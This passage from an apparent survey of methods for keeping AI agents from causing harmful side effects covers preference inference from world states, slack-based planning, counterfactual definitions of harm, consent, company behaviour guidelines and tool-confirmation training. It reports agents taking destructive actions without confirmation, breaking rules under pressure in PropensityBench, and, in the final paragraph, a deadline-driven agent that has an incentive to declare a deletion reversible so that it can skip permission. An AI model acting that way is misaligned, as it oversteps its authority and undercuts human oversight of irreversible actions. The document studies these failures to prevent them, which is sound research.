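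Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with relative reachability and with a simpler penalty on changes. One test involved a side effect that people want. A toy train needs a new battery every ten steps, and Alice wants it to keep running, but the robot's specified reward is only for standing at a purple door. Using a battery is irreversible, so the robots with either penalty let the train stop. The robot with the algorithm saw that one battery was missing and the train was running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and delivered the other battery.

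In another test, the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival therefore gave the robot no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Both penalties prevented this. The robot also left the vase intact when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered possible pasts in which she could have broken the vase but didn't.

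The method has another gap that is more worrying for catastrophic risk. Shah and colleagues point out that their algorithm would not infer that people want the air to contain oxygen, because nobody arranged for it to be there. They consider this a small problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. People also depend on the climate and on living soil, which they didn't create either.

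The algorithm can also misread what people have left undone. If it assumes Alice has had 100 steps to collect apples and finds only two in her basket, it infers she doesn't care much about apples. Similarly, an agent might take a roof that has leaked for years as a sign that the owner doesn't mind, when the owner can't afford a repair.

The 2019 version needed a perfect model of a tiny world and a list of features written by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the list with learned features and trained a network to simulate backwards in time. In simulated robot tasks, the method learned to perform fairly well from a few states, and in some cases imitated a skill from just one. These tasks involved robot movement, which is much simpler than inferring from a company's files which records its staff would miss.

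#### Learning from feedback

An agent may also learn from correction which side effects people mind. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex setting leaves something out, so an agent can have harmful effects that appear only after it is deployed. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that pushes a box over a rug because its model doesn't include the fact that a dirty rug matters. Users can tell the agent that they mind, or change the surroundings, for instance by rolling up the rug.

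Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, keep the task and the side effects as separate objectives. The agent first works out V\*, the highest score it could get on the task. The designer chooses an amount of *slack*, δ, and the agent considers every plan with

V_task ≥ V\* − δ

Among the plans that score within a set slack of the best possible score, V\*, the agent picks the one with the least harmful side effects. In the warehouse, V\* is 100 crates and the careful route moves about 97. A slack of 4 allows any plan that moves at least 96 crates, so the agent takes the careful route and saves the fire door. The method reduced side effects in three test domains.

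Slack is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it is in the same units as the task. An owner can more easily decide how many crates to give up than how many points to subtract for each unit of deviation. But the task always comes first. With a slack of two crates, the agent would take the fast route even if that killed someone, because it wouldn't be allowed to consider the careful route.

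Feedback also tends to arrive after the damage, which is tolerable for a rug that somebody can clean but not for a catastrophe.

#### Counting effects on other people's goals

Klassen and colleagues identify bad side effects by looking at what happens to everyone else. In their example of a truck that leaks oil, the leak is bad because it gets in the way of a beaver and a raccoon. They describe planners that minimize one of three numbers: how many facts change, how many of the others' possible goals become unreachable, or how many of those goals fail if the others keep following particular routines.

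These three versions can lead to different plans. Suppose oil blocks the raccoon's usual path, but the raccoon could still reach its den by a detour. Under the second version, this counts as harmless because the den is still reachable. Under the third, it counts as harm because a raccoon that sticks to its usual path will never get home. Planning software can handle all three versions by treating each kind of effect as a penalty to minimise. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning in *Be Considerate*, where the agent takes account of how well others could do after it has acted.

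This approach covers some harm that AUP can miss. Poisoning a lake might not change what the factory agent itself can do, but it would ruin the plans of people who drink the water. However, Klassen and colleagues wrote the goals in their examples by hand. They suggest learning people's likely goals from data. The planning methods also need to become more efficient before they can handle large problems.

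A simple count also gives every goal equal weight. If an agent locks a warehouse at night and keeps a burglar out, the burglar's goal counts as much as anyone else's. Someone still has to decide whose goals matter and how much.

### Harmed compared with what?

All these methods rely on some idea of what it means to make a person worse off. On the standard *counterfactual* account, an action harms someone if that person ends up worse off than they would have been without it. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson expressed this as a quantity that an AI system could calculate. In simplified form, it is

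harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

U_actual is how well things turn out for a person, and U_default is how well things would have turned out for them under a default action, such as giving no treatment.

Suppose half the patients with a disease recover on their own. Treatment A has no side effects and saves 60% of the others. Treatment B cures the disease in everyone but causes a fatal allergic reaction in 20% of patients, chosen at random. Either way, 80% of patients survive, so an agent that maximises survival has no preference between the treatments. But nobody dies because of treatment A, while treatment B kills 20% of the patients who would have recovered without it, which is 10% of all patients (0.5 × 0.2). Richens and colleagues also applied their method to a model of drug doses based on trial data, and the method found doses that were much less harmful and just as effective.

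Whether a side effect counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with. If the default is the agent doing nothing, an agent driving on a motorway could break a passenger's arm without it counting as harm, because doing nothing would cause a crash, which is worse.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different account in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). On their view, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some alternative and worse than a "default utility", roughly how well off they could normally expect to be. An agent that doesn't donate its spare computing time to cancer research leaves some patients worse off than they might have been, but it doesn't harm them, because they had no reason to expect the donation.

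Their account also uses Halpern's more careful definition of causation. This helps with the two agents that drained a reservoir, since neither is to blame under a simple comparison. Halpern's definition lets us keep some facts as they actually were when we imagine the alternative. Suppose each agent pumped out half the water. If we remove the first agent and hold fixed that the second pumped only half, the reservoir stays half full. The first agent is therefore a cause of the empty reservoir, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

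Defining harm relative to a default makes the question more precise, but somebody still has to set the default. Suppose a factory has dumped solvent into a lake for years, then puts an agent in charge of its waste, and the agent dumps just as much. If the default is last year's water quality, the agent harms nobody, but if people are entitled to clean water, it harms everyone who drinks from the lake. Measuring the solvent can't settle which default is right.

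#### Who can agree to a risk?

People often accept risks for themselves, as patients do before an operation. The owner of the warehouse can agree to lose a fire door, but can't accept on the night staff's behalf the risk of being trapped in a fire. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks only its user, so it could get permission from someone with no right to give it.

An agent can ask everyone affected if they are a few night staff, but not if they are a whole city. If everyone had to agree, a single refusal would stop almost any project, since even a delivery van puts strangers at some risk. Societies usually handle such risks through laws, permits and insurance instead of individual consent. An agent could do the same by treating a user's permission as covering only what that user has the authority to decide. It would then need to know who is responsible for what, which isn't always written down.

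### Written norms instead of numbers

The companies that make leading agents also give them written guidance. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, tells models to control and communicate side effects, especially costly or irreversible ones, but also notes that asking for confirmation too often burdens the user. Another section says that autonomous work should have an agreed scope, including which side effects are acceptable and when the work stops unless a person extends it. This deadline limits how long the agent works, but not how far into the future its objective reaches.

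The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile. Because waiting can waste a lot of time, it also encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that people can see and reverse. It tells Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a possible harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the people bearing the risk have consented.

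Both documents rely on the model's understanding of words such as "destructive" and "irreversible", rather than on a deviation measure or a penalty weight. The model learned what these words mean from human writing, which gives it a great deal of information about human values. But a model can understand a rule and still break it, as agents did under pressure in PropensityBench.

#### When agents learn to ask

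Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested how well small language models learn such rules. They built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels:

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (only calculates) | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't use it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Look up a meeting | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
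| Write | Move a meeting | First read what will change |
| Destructive | Delete a meeting, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can undo it once the recipient has read the message. A measure based on the size of the change would barely register it, since the email adds only one message to a mailbox.

A model called Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times in the main test. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained it on examples of good behaviour, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used.

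The habit of asking for confirmation didn't carry over as well. The model had learned to ask when it saw particular tool names, and it asked much less often when the names were new. Adding the effect labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. No version of the model learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. Training against examples of bad behaviour added nothing to what the models had learned from good ones. Developers who want an agent to ask may therefore have to show it asking in many different situations.

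These models are far smaller than the ones companies use for difficult work, and larger models may generalise better. But tool names also influenced much larger models in PropensityBench.

#### Rules that a large reward can't outweigh

A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the task score to have a maximum. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that a fixed penalty is enough to deter the agent only if the agent's possible gains are limited and the penalty exceeds them. A *veto* removes the harmful action from the agent's options, however much the agent would gain from it.

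In Balogh's small test world, a person asks for water and the agent has two steps to provide it. The water may be poisoned. Each action gets a grade from 0 to 1 for how acceptable its consequences are, and the agent may choose only actions graded at least 0.5, if any exist. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, giving it to the person scores 0. Doing other work harms nobody immediately but scores 0.2, because it leaves too little time to help safely. Replacing the water scores 1, so it is the only action the agent may take. Agents restricted this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

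The grades came from a list of harms that Balogh wrote. Balogh also proves that if an agent's objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, it learns the same behaviour however designers label the harms. The values have to come from outside the agent, as they do with a penalty.

The rule "ask before any irreversible action" blocks such actions until a person approves them. It protects a database better than a modest penalty would, but it also makes the agent ask before deleting a temporary file. If an agent asks 200 questions a day and each takes ten seconds to read, somebody spends more than half an hour on them and may stop reading carefully. A penalty can help the agent choose which questions to ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a sign that the agent should consult the designer. A score like POLAR's, based on whether the agent can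 undo an action, could serve the same purpose.

A deadline makes it harder to rely on an agent asking for permission. Suppose the agent has to restore a database by six o'clock and needs permission to delete a storage volume, but its operator goes home at five. If it gets no score for an unfinished job, it has a reason to decide that the deletion is reversible and doesn't need permission. Designers can weaken that incentive by giving the agent a good score for stopping at six, leaving the volume intact and sending the operator a clear question.
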